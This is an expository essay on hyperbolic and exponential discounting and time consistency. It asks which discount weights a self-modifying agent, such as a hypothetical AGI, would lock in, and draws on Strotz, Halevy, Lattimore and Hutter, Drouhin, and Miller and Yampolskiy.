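# What Preferences a Self-Modifying, Time-Inconsistent Agent Would Lock In

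## What makes an agent time-inconsistent, and why would it want to rewrite itself?

An agent discounts the future when it values a reward less the longer it must wait for it. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $100 next year is discounting. There are often ordinary reasons to do so, such as the risk that the later payment never arrives. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, separate those reasons from a plain preference for having good things sooner, which they call time preference. The puzzle comes from time preference, so we will assume that every promised reward is certain to arrive.

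An agent is time-inconsistent if it ranks the same dated outcomes differently at different moments. Some kinds of discounting cause this, so the agent may make a plan on Monday and drop it on Tuesday without having learned anything new. People manage the problem with deadlines, locked savings accounts and promises to friends. An agent that could edit its own preferences could address the problem more directly by changing what its later selves want. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) examines this case for an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of a time-inconsistent agent that could change its own preferences.

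### Discount functions

A discount function D gives the weight an agent puts on a reward according to how far off the reward is. A reward available now has weight 1. If the weight at two days is 1/3, then 30 to be had in two days is worth 10 to the agent today. To compare whole plans, the agent multiplies what it gets in each period (strictly, the utility of what it gets) by the weight for that delay, and adds up:

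value now = D(0)·u₀ + D(1)·u₁ + D(2)·u₂ + …

Economists mostly use exponential discounting, in which each period multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, so that D(t) = δᵗ. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937 and stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Frederick and colleagues attributed its later dominance to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula.

Psychologists studying how people and animals choose found a different curve, called hyperbolic discounting. The weight at delay t is 1/(1+κt), where κ sets how steep the curve is, so the weight falls quickly at first and slowly later. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed this formula in the 1980s. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler approximation, with weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. A β below 1 reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate, and after that first drop the weights fall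 at a constant rate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and David Laibson later made it the standard tool for modelling a single person's saving.

| Delay in periods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
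| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.96 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The important quantity in these rows is the ratio of each weight to the one before it. For the exponential agent, this ratio is always 0.9. The hyperbolic agent's weight drops by half over the first period, by a third over the next, and by only a sixth between the fourth period and the fifth. The quasi-hyperbolic agent's weight drops by a large proportion at first, then by the same small proportion each period.

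People do seem to discount steeply at first. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. The evidence for a declining rate is weaker over longer periods. When Frederick and colleagues set aside all studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no further decline. Daniel Read (2001) found roughly equal rates over three successive eight-month intervals, and suggested that people discount more in total when a period is divided into shorter ones. So a hyperbola may describe people only roughly, but the difficulty with plans doesn't depend on the exact curve.

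### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy show the difficulty with a small example. An agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so it gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday.

On Monday the 16 is one day away and worth ½ × 16 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth ⅓ × 30 = 10, so Monday's self wants Tuesday's self to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and worth its full 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth ½ × 30 = 15, so Tuesday's self takes the 16.

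Between Monday and Tuesday, the value of the 16 doubled, while the value of the 30 grew by only half. The agent should wait whenever it gives Wednesday more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the weight it gives Tuesday. That ratio is 0.75 on Sunday, 0.67 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, so the agent becomes less patient as the rewards get closer, and by Tuesday it no longer prefers to wait.

An exponential agent facing the same choice has the same ratio, δ, on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. If δ = 0.6, it plans to wait and does, while at δ = 0.5 it plans to take the 16 and does. Impatience alone therefore doesn't cause time inconsistency, since an exponential agent carries out its plans however impatient it is.

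Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the hyperbolic agent is rational by the usual economic definition, which requires only that an agent's preferences at a given moment be complete and free of cycles and that it act on them. Each day, this agent picks what it then most prefers. Its preferences on one day conflict with its preferences on another, but the definition doesn't require consistency over time.

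### Weights that move and weights that stay

On Monday the agent gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3. Wednesday may get 1/3 because it is two days away, in which case its weight will rise to 1/2 on Tuesday and to 1 on Wednesday. This is sliding discounting, in which the agent measures each day's delay from the present. Alternatively, the agent may give 1/3 to that particular Wednesday and keep giving it 1/3 however near it comes. Such an agent has calendar-indexed preferences.

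| | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Weight on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, on Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Sliding agent, on Tuesday | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Calendar-indexed agent, on Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

On Monday, these agents rank future rewards identically. On Tuesday, the calendar-indexed agent still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits for the 30. Its preference does not reverse, even though its weights lie on the same hyperbola that caused the other agent's reversal.

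At the start of the modern literature, the economist Robert Strotz distinguished weighting a future pleasure by how far off it is from weighting it by its calendar date. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he imagined looking forward to drinking champagne on the 26th of September. He might value it according to how many days away it is, or because the 26th is his birthday. If only the date counts, the weight does not change as the day approaches. Strotz saw that economists had overlooked the difference because it has no consequences in a theory that keeps the present fixed. He also proved that, among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential keeps an agent to its original plan.

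Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, goes further and argues that the shape of the discount curve is a distraction. Planning for his eight-year-old daughter, he might discount at 10 per cent a year up to 2015 and at 5 per cent from then until 2025, because he expects her to grow more patient. The plan is stable as long as each rate stays tied to the same calendar years. It would become unstable if every year he applied 10 per cent to the next seven years. (Rasmusen calls all date-based discounting "exponential", which is broader than the usual sense of a constant δ.) He is right about what produces the inconsistency, but shape still matters for an agent whose curve moves forward with the present, because that movement causes no inconsistency if the curve is exponential in the usual sense.

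Philosophers have their own names for the pair. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, calls a bias "centered" if one can describe it only by reference to the agent's present, and "uncentered" if it attaches to certain times regardless of when the present is. His example of an uncentered bias is Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on any other day, whether the Monday is past, present or future. This preference may well be odd, but Garfield ranks the same pains the same way every day.

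Laboratory experiments provide only limited evidence of sliding. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. In the studies that Frederick and colleagues cite, subjects expressed both preferences at the same time. Concluding that they would switch after 30 days requires assuming that their discount function stays the same and moves forward with them. That is a reasonable guess about humans, but it might fail for a rewritten agent.

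### What the agent can do about it

A naive agent believes that its future selves will share its present preferences and follow its plan, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that they will not. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a naive agent plays video games today and sincerely intends to clean its room tomorrow. The next day it makes the same plan, so the room stays dirty.

Suppose that on Monday someone offers the agent a sure 18 on Tuesday in exchange for giving up the choice between 16 and 30. On Monday the agent values the 18 at 9. A naive agent refuses because it expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. A sophisticated agent knows it would end up taking the 16, which it values at 8 on Monday, so it accepts the 18. Strotz called the sophisticated agent's policy consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those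 one will actually follow.

Strotz's other strategy was precommitment, in which the agent makes its later self do what its present self wants. Monday's self might arrange a fine of 2 for taking the 16. Tuesday's self would then compare 14 with 15 and wait, so it would never pay the fine. Monday's self might also remove the option. The standard illustration is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People do seek such arrangements. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let executive-education students at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness, and many chose deadlines before the end of term although they could have left all three until then.

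All these devices restrict what an agent does without changing what it wants. Odysseus at the mast still wants to go to the Sirens, and Tuesday's self, under threat of the fine, still gives Wednesday half the weight it gives Tuesday. An agent could instead change the preference itself, so that Tuesday's self waits because it would rather wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes a similar distinction between arranging outside incentives or force and causing oneself to reason or choose differently. It also describes a third approach, due to Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, on which a rational agent can sometimes stick to its plan even though its current preferences favour dropping it. If that view is correct, some agents have less need of either remedy. But the view is disputed, and it does not help an agent that always acts on its current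 preferences.

Changing the later self's preferences has practical advantages over binding its actions. A bound self has a reason to look for a way out, and changing its preferences removes that reason. Binding also requires foresight. Monday's self can forbid the 16 because it knows about that option, but it may not know what choices will come up next year. Strotz thought people seldom precommit because this sort of uncertainty makes them want to keep their options open. With altered weights, the later self could apply them to choices that nobody foresaw and still use whatever it had learned by then.

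### Why Monday's self gains

If Monday's self does nothing, it gets 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8. If it can make Tuesday's self wait, it gets 30 on Wednesday, which it values at 10. The change is worth 2 to it, so if utility is proportional to reward, it would give up any reward below 2 on Monday to make Tuesday's self wait.

If its preferences were left alone, Tuesday's self would regard the change as a loss of 1, since it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15. So the two selves disagree about whether the rewrite is a gain, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to add their interests together. Strotz compared the person over time to a family of brothers, each of whom controls the estate for a while and favours different members of the family. The case for the rewrite requires only that Monday's self moves first and acts on its own preferences, not that it is wiser than Tuesday's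 self or has a better claim.

Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same point by treating an agent's future selves as, in some sense, other agents. An agent may have reason to change its own preferences if this makes others behave better towards it. For example, an intrinsic dislike of giving in to blackmail could be worth having if would-be blackmailers can see it. The agent's future selves are among those whose behaviour it wants to improve. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent could not just be content to let Tuesday's self choose differently, because an agent that preferred its future preferences would already have them. This argument doesn't cover every possible agent, since one that valued letting its later selves have their own way would have something to weigh against the 2. But it does hold for an agent that cares only about dated rewards, weighted as above.

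### Two candidate answers

One view is that Monday's self should rewrite itself as an exponential discounter. It would pick some δ and apply it to every period from then on, and its later selves would never again overturn its plans. Strotz supposed that something similar happens in humans. He thought most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that upbringing can sometimes change their tastes until the function really is exponential.

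The other answer is that Monday's self should fix its current weights to calendar dates. Tuesday would always have a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday 1/3, even for Tuesday's self. Miller and Yampolskiy give this answer, with a formula that counts time from the date of the rewrite.

In a short LessWrong post, *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) conjectured that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one point in time. People cannot force their future selves to comply, so he conjectured that they might instead settle on a single discount rate. The post does not derive either claim.

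The choice between 16 and 30 doesn't distinguish the two answers, because the calendar-indexed agent waits for the 30 and so does an exponential agent with any δ above 0.53. The two agents can differ on other choices, such as 16 on Thursday or 24 on Friday. The calendar-indexed agent uses Monday's weights for those days, 1/4 and 1/5, so it values the rewards at 4 and 4.8 and waits. On Thursday, an exponential agent with δ = 0.6 values Friday's 24 at 14.4, so it takes the 16.

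## Must time-consistent preferences be exponential?

An agent that wants its later selves to follow its plans doesn't have to become an exponential discounter. The calendar-indexed agent's weights lie on a hyperbola, yet it waits for Wednesday's 30 just as it planned to. Economists have often treated exponential discounting as the only kind that keeps an agent to its plans, but this is true only for agents whose weights slide forward with the present. The condition is easy to overlook because people tend to confuse several different properties of an agent's preferences.

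### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gives each property an exact definition. He describes an agent by a series of preferences, one for each date on which it might choose. Suppose that today the agent is indifferent between a reward x on day a and a reward y on day b. Then, for any number of days k:

- Its preferences are stationary if today it is also indifferent between x on day a + k and y on day b + k.
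- They are time-invariant if, k days from now, it will be indifferent between x on day a + k and y on day b + k.
- They are time-consistent if, k days from now, it will still be indifferent between x on day a and y on day b.

Each condition must hold in both directions and for every pair of rewards. Halevy uses indifference to keep the definitions short. If the agent prefers more to less and sooner to later, the same conditions also determine its strict preferences.

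Stationarity concerns choices made at a single moment, so an experimenter can test it in one sitting. Time consistency compares the agent's preferences on two occasions between the same rewards on the same dates. Time invariance also compares two occasions, but the reward dates shift by the time between them, so the delays stay the same.

The hyperbolic agent from the earlier example, with κ = 1, shows that preferences can be time-invariant without being stationary or time-consistent. On Monday it is indifferent between 20 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, since it values each at 10. Stationarity would require it also to be indifferent on Monday between 20 on Wednesday and 30 on Thursday, but it values these at 6.7 and 7.5. If its weights slide, then on Tuesday it values 20 on Wednesday and 30 on Thursday at 10 each, as time invariance requires. But on Tuesday it values an immediate 20 at 20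 and Wednesday's 30 at 15, so it is not time-consistent, because it now prefers the 20 when on Monday it was indifferent.

With calendar-indexed weights, the results on Tuesday are reversed. The agent still values 20 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday at 10 each, so it is time-consistent. But it values 20 on Wednesday at 6.7 and 30 on Thursday at 7.5, so it is not time-invariant.

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
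|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same δ every day | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, calendar-indexed | no | no | yes |
| Exponential, but δ changes from day to day | yes | no | no |

The agent in the last row shows that exponential discounting doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose it discounts exponentially on each day, but with δ = 0.6 on Monday and δ = 0.5 on Tuesday. On Monday it values Tuesday's 16 at 9.6 and Wednesday's 30 at 10.8, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it drops the plan and takes the 16.

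### Any two of the properties imply the third

No row of the table has exactly two "yes" entries, and Halevy proves that none could. Each case of the proof starts with an agent that is indifferent today between x on day a and y on day b.

Suppose an agent's preferences are time-consistent and time-invariant, and today it is indifferent between reward x on day a and reward y on day b. By time invariance, k days from now it will be indifferent between x on day a + k and y on day b + k. By time consistency, its preferences between those two rewards are the same today as they will be then. So it is already indifferent between them today, which means its preferences are stationary.

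Now suppose the agent's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and that today it is indifferent between x on day a and y on day b. By time invariance, k days from now it will be indifferent between x on day a + k and y on day b + k. By stationarity at that later date, it will remain indifferent if both rewards are moved k days earlier. It will therefore still be indifferent between x on day a and y on day b, so its preferences are time-consistent.

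Finally, suppose the preferences are stationary and time-consistent, and the agent is now indifferent between x on day a and y on day b. Time consistency implies that it will still be indifferent between them k days from now. Stationarity at that date implies that it will also be indifferent between x on day a + k and y on day b + k, so the preferences are time-invariant.

An agent that adds up weighted rewards has stationary preferences only if the weight falls by the same factor with each further period of delay, which is exponential discounting. If such an agent is time-consistent and its preferences are also time-invariant, it must therefore discount exponentially. If its preferences aren't time-invariant, the proof doesn't show that it must. An agent that has locked in a hyperbolic discount curve gives up time invariance, which allows its plans to be consistent.

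### Strotz's theorem and its condition

Strotz derived the exponential discount function by asking when a person would stick to a plan for spending down a fixed stock. Under the best plan, consuming a little more would add the same discounted utility at every date, because otherwise the person could do better by moving some consumption from one date to another. When the person later plans again with what is left, the discount function has the same shape but starts from the new present.

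The original plan remains best only if the new weights on the remaining dates are in the same proportions as the old weights. For a sliding discount function, the weight must therefore fall by the same percentage over a given year whether that year is about to begin or is ten years away. Only the exponential function has this property. Strotz called this the harmony case. In his example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. The two years have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so the person makes the same decision again.

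If the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, and the discount function never changes, then the agent is therefore time-consistent exactly when D(t) = δᵗ. In Halevy's terms, Strotz assumed that discounting is time-invariant, and under time invariance, preferences are consistent exactly when they are stationary.

### Weights in fixed proportions

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption that the weights slide. Their agent acts in discrete steps and receives a reward at each one. At every time k, it may use a new list of weights for the dates from k onwards. They count the agent as time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the plan that is best by its weights at one time is also best by its weights at any other time, for all the steps still to come.

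Their Theorem 13 says which agents pass this test. An agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each time k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

weight at time k on date t = αₖ × weight at time 1 on date t, for every date t from k onwards.

The agent may therefore scale its weights up or down as time passes, but it must multiply them all by the same factor. The calendar-indexed agent from the earlier example gives Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If on Tuesday it doubled them to 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so that the present had weight 1 again, it would make the same choices. The sliding agent's Tuesday weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Compared with Monday, it has multiplied Tuesday's weight by 2, Wednesday's by 1.5 and Thursday's by 1.33. Because these factors differ, there must be some possible choice about which it changes its mind.

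One direction of the proof is simple, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays best. The same holds when rewards are uncertain, since expected value scales in the same way.

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with only two plans. One yields a reward r₁ at date t₁ and the other a reward r₂ at a later date t₂. They set r₁/r₂ equal to the agent's time-1 weight on t₂ divided by its time-1 weight on t₁, so that the agent is indifferent at time 1. A time-consistent agent must then also be indifferent at time k. If it strictly preferred one reward at time k, that reward could be made slightly smaller and the agent would still prefer it at time k, but at time 1 it would prefer the other. So the ratio of the two weights must be the same at both times, which means that the weights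 at time k are the weights at time 1 multiplied by the same number.

The same argument applies to t₂ and the next date t₃. The number for t₁ and t₂ must equal the number for t₂ and t₃, because both give the change in the weight on t₂. Going on like this from date to date, a single αₖ covers them all. (A date with weight zero at time 1 must also have weight zero at time k, and the other way round.)

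The rewards of 16 and 30 are such a test because their ratio lies between the sliding agent's weight ratios on Monday (2/3) and Tuesday (1/2). The agent would also reverse its preference between any other two rewards whose ratio falls in that range.

Strotz's theorem now takes only a few lines. On Monday, a sliding agent gives weight D(n + 1) to a date that is n + 1 days away. On Tuesday that date is n days away, so its weight is D(n). If the agent is time-consistent, there is a single number α such that

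D(n) = α × D(n + 1), for every n.

Since D(0) = 1, it follows that D(1) = 1/α, D(2) = 1/α², and so on. Writing δ for 1/α gives D(n) = δⁿ, which is exponential discounting. The first step of the argument uses sliding, where Tuesday's weight for a date depends only on how far off that date is on Tuesday. Without that step, the theorem doesn't restrict the shape of the weights.

Any list of date weights is time-consistent if the agent keeps using it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can start with any weights at time 1 and use the same ones at every later time, which makes every αₖ equal to 1. All time-consistent agents of this kind keep the same weights, apart from scaling. The weights could follow a hyperbola, rise for ten years and then fall, or be doubled on Thursdays. An agent can also value all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignore everything after it, though it would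 be inconsistent if it kept moving that date forward.

Time consistency restricts how an agent's discount weights at different times relate to each other, but it barely restricts the weights at any one time. Wanting its plans to last therefore gives an agent about to rewrite itself no reason to prefer an exponential curve to the alternatives. The agent must choose the weights based on what it wants when it rewrites itself.

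The proportions don't have to match perfectly for the agent to do reasonably well. Lattimore and Hutter also asked whether small errors, such as rounding in a computer's exponential weights, could lead to disastrous changes of plan. They proved that the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is limited by the total change in its weights from step to step, so a tiny total change can cause only a tiny loss.

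### How the condition was lost

Strotz derived the exponential function from time consistency, for sliding weights. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived it from stationarity, for agents that add up the value of each period. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, argues that because both properties led to the same formula, economists gradually began to treat them as one. Stationarity thereby gained some of the appeal of time consistency, which many people regard as a requirement of rationality. Stationarity has little appeal of its own, and Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, whose 1982 definition of it is now standard, said that they knew of no persuasive argument for it as a psychological assumption.

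Drouhin also finds that Strotz's theorem excludes less than it seems to. In Strotz's model, the utility of consuming something may itself vary with the calendar date, as in his example of birthday champagne. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially, but the utility it gets from consuming c on day s happens to be

u(c, s) = δ⁻ˢ × v(c) / (1 + s).

On day t, the agent multiplies this by the discount factor δˢ⁻ᵗ, which gives δ⁻ᵗ × v(c) / (1 + s). The factor δ⁻ᵗ is the same for every future day, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. They depend only on the rest of the expression, which is a hyperbola fixed to the calendar. The agent formally has an exponential discount function, but it behaves exactly like the calendar-indexed agent. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential part of Strotz's formula "a mathematical artefact".

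Drouhin's own theorem covers every agent that adds up the value of consumption over time, even if tastes change with age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when the value it assigns on day t to consuming c on day s equals a factor that depends only on t times a value that depends only on c and s, possibly plus a term that consumption cannot affect. H. Stuart Burness had proved a version for discount functions in 1976, but by Drouhin's account it attracted very little attention.

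*Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin, 2009) had already given examples of hyperbolic discounting that pass the test. In one, a person aged t gives age s a weight of t/s. At 20, this person gives age 40 a weight of 1/2 and age 60 a weight of 1/3. At 30, the weights are 3/4 and 1/2. Both have risen by half, so the person's plans for those ages don't change. But the preferences are not time-invariant, because a delay of 20 years halves the weight at age 20, while at age 30 a delay of 30 years is needed.

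A later version of the paper, Drouhin (2019), includes an agent whose weights vary with the seasons, and people who discount the future because they may die before it arrives. Suppose someone of 30 has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 70, a 60 per cent chance of reaching 80, and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 90. If this person reaches 70, the chances of reaching 80 and 90 rise to 75 and 25 per cent. Both have increased by the same factor, 1.25, so surviving to 70 gives no reason to revise the plan, even though the risk of death is far from constant over a lifetime.

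If Drouhin is right, many experiments that researchers took as evidence of time inconsistency could not have shown it. Richard Thaler's 1981 study, "Some empirical evidence on dynamic inconsistency", asked people what later sums would match $15 now, but their answers are evidence only against stationarity. To test whether people change their minds, researchers have to ask the same people again later.

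### Asking the same people twice

Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He chose a class that met every week, so collecting a later payment would take no extra effort and the students could be fairly sure they would get it. Each student went through lists of choices between a sum on one date and another sum a week later. In the lists with larger stakes, the sooner payment was always $100 and the later one ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. The amount at which students switched to the later payment showed how much they wanted for waiting a week.

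Halevy measured this three times:

- in week 0, for a choice between that day and a week later;
- in week 0, for a choice between week 4 and week 5;
- in week 4, for the same choice between week 4 and week 5.

The student's choices are stationary if the two answers from week 0 are equal, time-invariant if the two answers about an immediate payment are equal, and time-consistent if the two answers about weeks 4 and 5 are equal.

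In the main experiment, students knew from the start that they would choose again, and that their first and second decisions about weeks 4 and 5 were equally likely to count. This gave them a reason to take both seriously, but it might also have led some to hedge by giving the same answer twice. So Halevy ran another experiment in which the second round came after five weeks, the students didn't know beforehand what it would involve, and only their second decisions determined the payment for that round. After excluding students who missed the second round or gave unusable answers, he had 117 in the main experiment and 59 in the other.

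| Properties of the student's choices ($100 lists) | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time-consistent only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Time-invariant only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationary only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In total, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second were time-consistent, meaning that their two answers matched to the dollar. Allowing a difference of $1 raises these figures to 60 and 56 per cent. The two experiments gave similar results, which suggests that hedging doesn't explain the consistent answers.

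The standard account of time inconsistency is a sliding discount function that falls steeply at first. Someone with this function would be time-invariant but neither stationary nor consistent, and would want more for waiting when the sooner payment was immediate. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 fit this description. More students were stationary but neither time-invariant nor consistent. They looked like exponential discounters in week 0, but had changed their minds by the second round.

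Halevy suggests two ordinary reasons for some of these patterns. A student who didn't fully trust the experimenter might insist on money now but be more patient when both payments were in the future. If the experimenter was still there with the money in week 4, the student would have no reason to revise that choice, and so would be consistent but not stationary. Other students may have been short of cash. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who always took an immediate $100 in at least one round, only 4 were time-invariant. Excluding those 25 raises the share of time-consistent students from 48 to 55 per cent.

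The experiment is better evidence against assuming time invariance than for any particular account of human discounting. The students chose between sums of money, which they could spend whenever they liked, and the delays were only a week. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found time inconsistency in choices about when to do unpleasant work, but not in choices about money. Halevy thinks their design may explain the difference, because people chose first in the laboratory and later online. Some of the 24 and 16 students in his own experiment who showed none of the properties may just have answered carelessly. Still, the results make it hard to infer how someone will choose next month from the shape of their discount function today.

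### Wine and the days around it

The circumstances of the students who ran out of cash changed between the two rounds, which could make their preferences look different even if what they fundamentally wanted had stayed the same. Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* uses a similar example to argue that Halevy's framework contains a hidden assumption.

Someone likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want it every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows she will have some in nine days. She prefers to have wine today and to go without it in ten days. This violates stationarity, but her preferences are time-consistent, because when the tenth day comes she will still prefer to go without.

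By Halevy's theorem, she must violate time invariance. In a sense she does, because today she prefers to have wine right away, and in ten days she will prefer not to. But her tastes haven't changed, since on both days she wants wine exactly when she had none the day before. Schwarz concludes that we can't ask whether an agent prefers one thing on one date to another thing on another date without specifying what happens on the surrounding days, since the answer may depend on it. Ignoring those days assumes that preferences are separable across time, meaning that how an agent ranks its options for one date does not depend on what it gets on other dates. Halevy says in a footnote that he doesn't assume this, but Schwarz thinks he does.

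The footnote is right about the proof. Each step replaces one indifference with another, and no step depends on how rewards on different days combine. Fishburn and Rubinstein also mention that "wine on day 10" can be read as a whole history with wine on day 10 and nothing of interest on any other day. The theorem then holds without separability. But as Schwarz points out, almost no real choice is between histories like that. Applying the theorem to a person whose life contains more than the reward means assuming that the rest of that life doesn't affect how they rank the rewards, which brings in separability.

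Schwarz's remedy is to let preferences range over whole histories, including the past. He argues that time invariance and time consistency then no longer imply stationarity in the usual sense. They still imply the weaker condition that moving two entire histories by the same number of days never changes which one the agent prefers. Suppose an agent prefers history A to history B. By time invariance, k days from now it will prefer A delayed by k days to B delayed by k days. By time consistency, it already has that preference today. The wine drinker meets this condition because her preference for a glass of wine moves with the dry days on either side of it.

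The theorems about weights are less exposed to the objection. They require an agent to add up its rewards, but the reward on a given day may depend on what happened before. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row. Strotz also let the utility at each date depend in any way on earlier and later consumption, provided it didn't depend on when the person was making the plan. On this approach, wine is worth less to the drinker the day after she has drunk wine, but the weight on that day doesn't change. She would be time-inconsistent only if the ratios between her weights on different days changed as time passed, and nothing in the example suggests that they do.

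## What would the agent write if it could choose freely?

An agent is time-consistent if the weight it gives each calendar date never changes. Infinitely many sets of weights meet this condition, and an agent about to rewrite itself can only compare them using its current preferences. It therefore wants its successor (itself, after the rewrite) to make the choices it would now make on the successor's behalf. It can ensure this by giving the successor its current weights, fixed to calendar dates.

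The argument for this assumes that the rewrite is free, complete and reliable. A complete rewrite lets the agent give each later date any weight it likes, and a reliable one means that the successor acts on those weights and keeps them. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about rewards and when they arrive. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an artificial general intelligence might dislike the act of changing its preferences, which would give it a reason not to change them.

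Finally, the argument assumes that nobody else reacts to the rewrite, as would-be blackmailers might. The successor's preferences then affect the agent only through what the successor does. Few real agents would meet all these conditions, but the idealized case shows what an agent would aim for if it were unconstrained.

### The best successor

Let s be the date of the rewrite and u(t) the utility the agent gets on calendar date t. On date s, the agent values a plan at

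value at s = D(0)·u(s) + D(1)·u(s + 1) + D(2)·u(s + 2) + …

so each date t has the weight D(t − s). A plan here says what to do after every possible course of events, and if the outcome is uncertain, u(t) is the expected utility.

At least one of the plans open to the agent has the highest value at s. The successor can only choose among these same plans, so the agent can do no better than a successor that carries out a plan with that value. Suppose the successor's weight on each date t is c × D(t − s), for some positive number c. Multiplying all the weights by c doesn't change which plans are best, so this successor carries out a plan that is best for the agent at s.

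If the successor's weights are not proportional to D(t − s), it will disagree with the agent about some pair of dated rewards, by the argument behind Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13. An agent that knew exactly which choices were coming could use other weights, since any δ above 0.53 secures Wednesday's 30. But it would gain nothing by doing so, and if it thinks any pair of rewards might come up, proportional weights are strictly better.

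The successor doesn't need instructions for particular situations. Suppose that on day 0 the agent prefers 20 on day 10 to 16 on day 9, and on day 9 the successor learns that the 20 has only an even chance of arriving. Using day 0's weights of 1/10 for day 9 and 1/11 for day 10, it values the 16 at 1.6 and the uncertain 20 at 0.91, so it takes the 16. The agent would have wanted this on day 0 if it had known about the odds. A simple commitment to wait until day 10 would have forced the successor to take the worse option.

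Economists have long used the same standard for agents that can bind their later selves. *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007) notes that a decision-maker with this ability can carry out the policy that is best from its own perspective. A perfect rewrite leads to the same actions as that policy.

The derivation also assumes that a best plan exists. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 every day forever and a reward of 2 every day forever would both have infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by considering only environments in which expected rewards shrink fast enough in the long run. They also suggest raising 1 + κt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and hardly changes the curve. The problem doesn't depend on whether the weights are fixed to the calendar, and it disappears if the agent only has to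 plan for a limited number of days.

### Miller and Yampolskiy's formula

Miller and Yampolskiy write out the result for the hyperbola with κ = 1. Before the rewrite, the agent gives a weight of 1/(1 + t) to the utility it expects t periods from now. Afterwards it uses

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is its age, the number of periods since the rewrite. With each day that passes, a given reward comes one day closer and the successor gets one day older, so t + m stays the same. A reward on day 10 has a weight of 1/11 on day 0, when t is 10 and m is 0. On day 7 it is three days away and the successor is seven days old, so the weight is still 1/11.

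The same method works for any discount function D. When m periods have passed since the rewrite, a reward t periods away arrives t + m periods after the rewrite, so the successor gives it weight D(t + m). The successor only needs to know D and m.

m has to start at the rewrite. When they discuss relativity later in their paper, Miller and Yampolskiy describe the new preferences as depending on the time since the AGI was created, but their formula doesn't count from creation. Counting from creation would give the wrong answer unless the two dates coincided. Suppose an agent rewrites itself nine days after its creation and counts from its creation. It would give today a weight of 1/10 and tomorrow 1/11, so tomorrow would be worth 91 per cent as much as today. By its own preferences at the time of the rewrite, tomorrow is worth only half as much.

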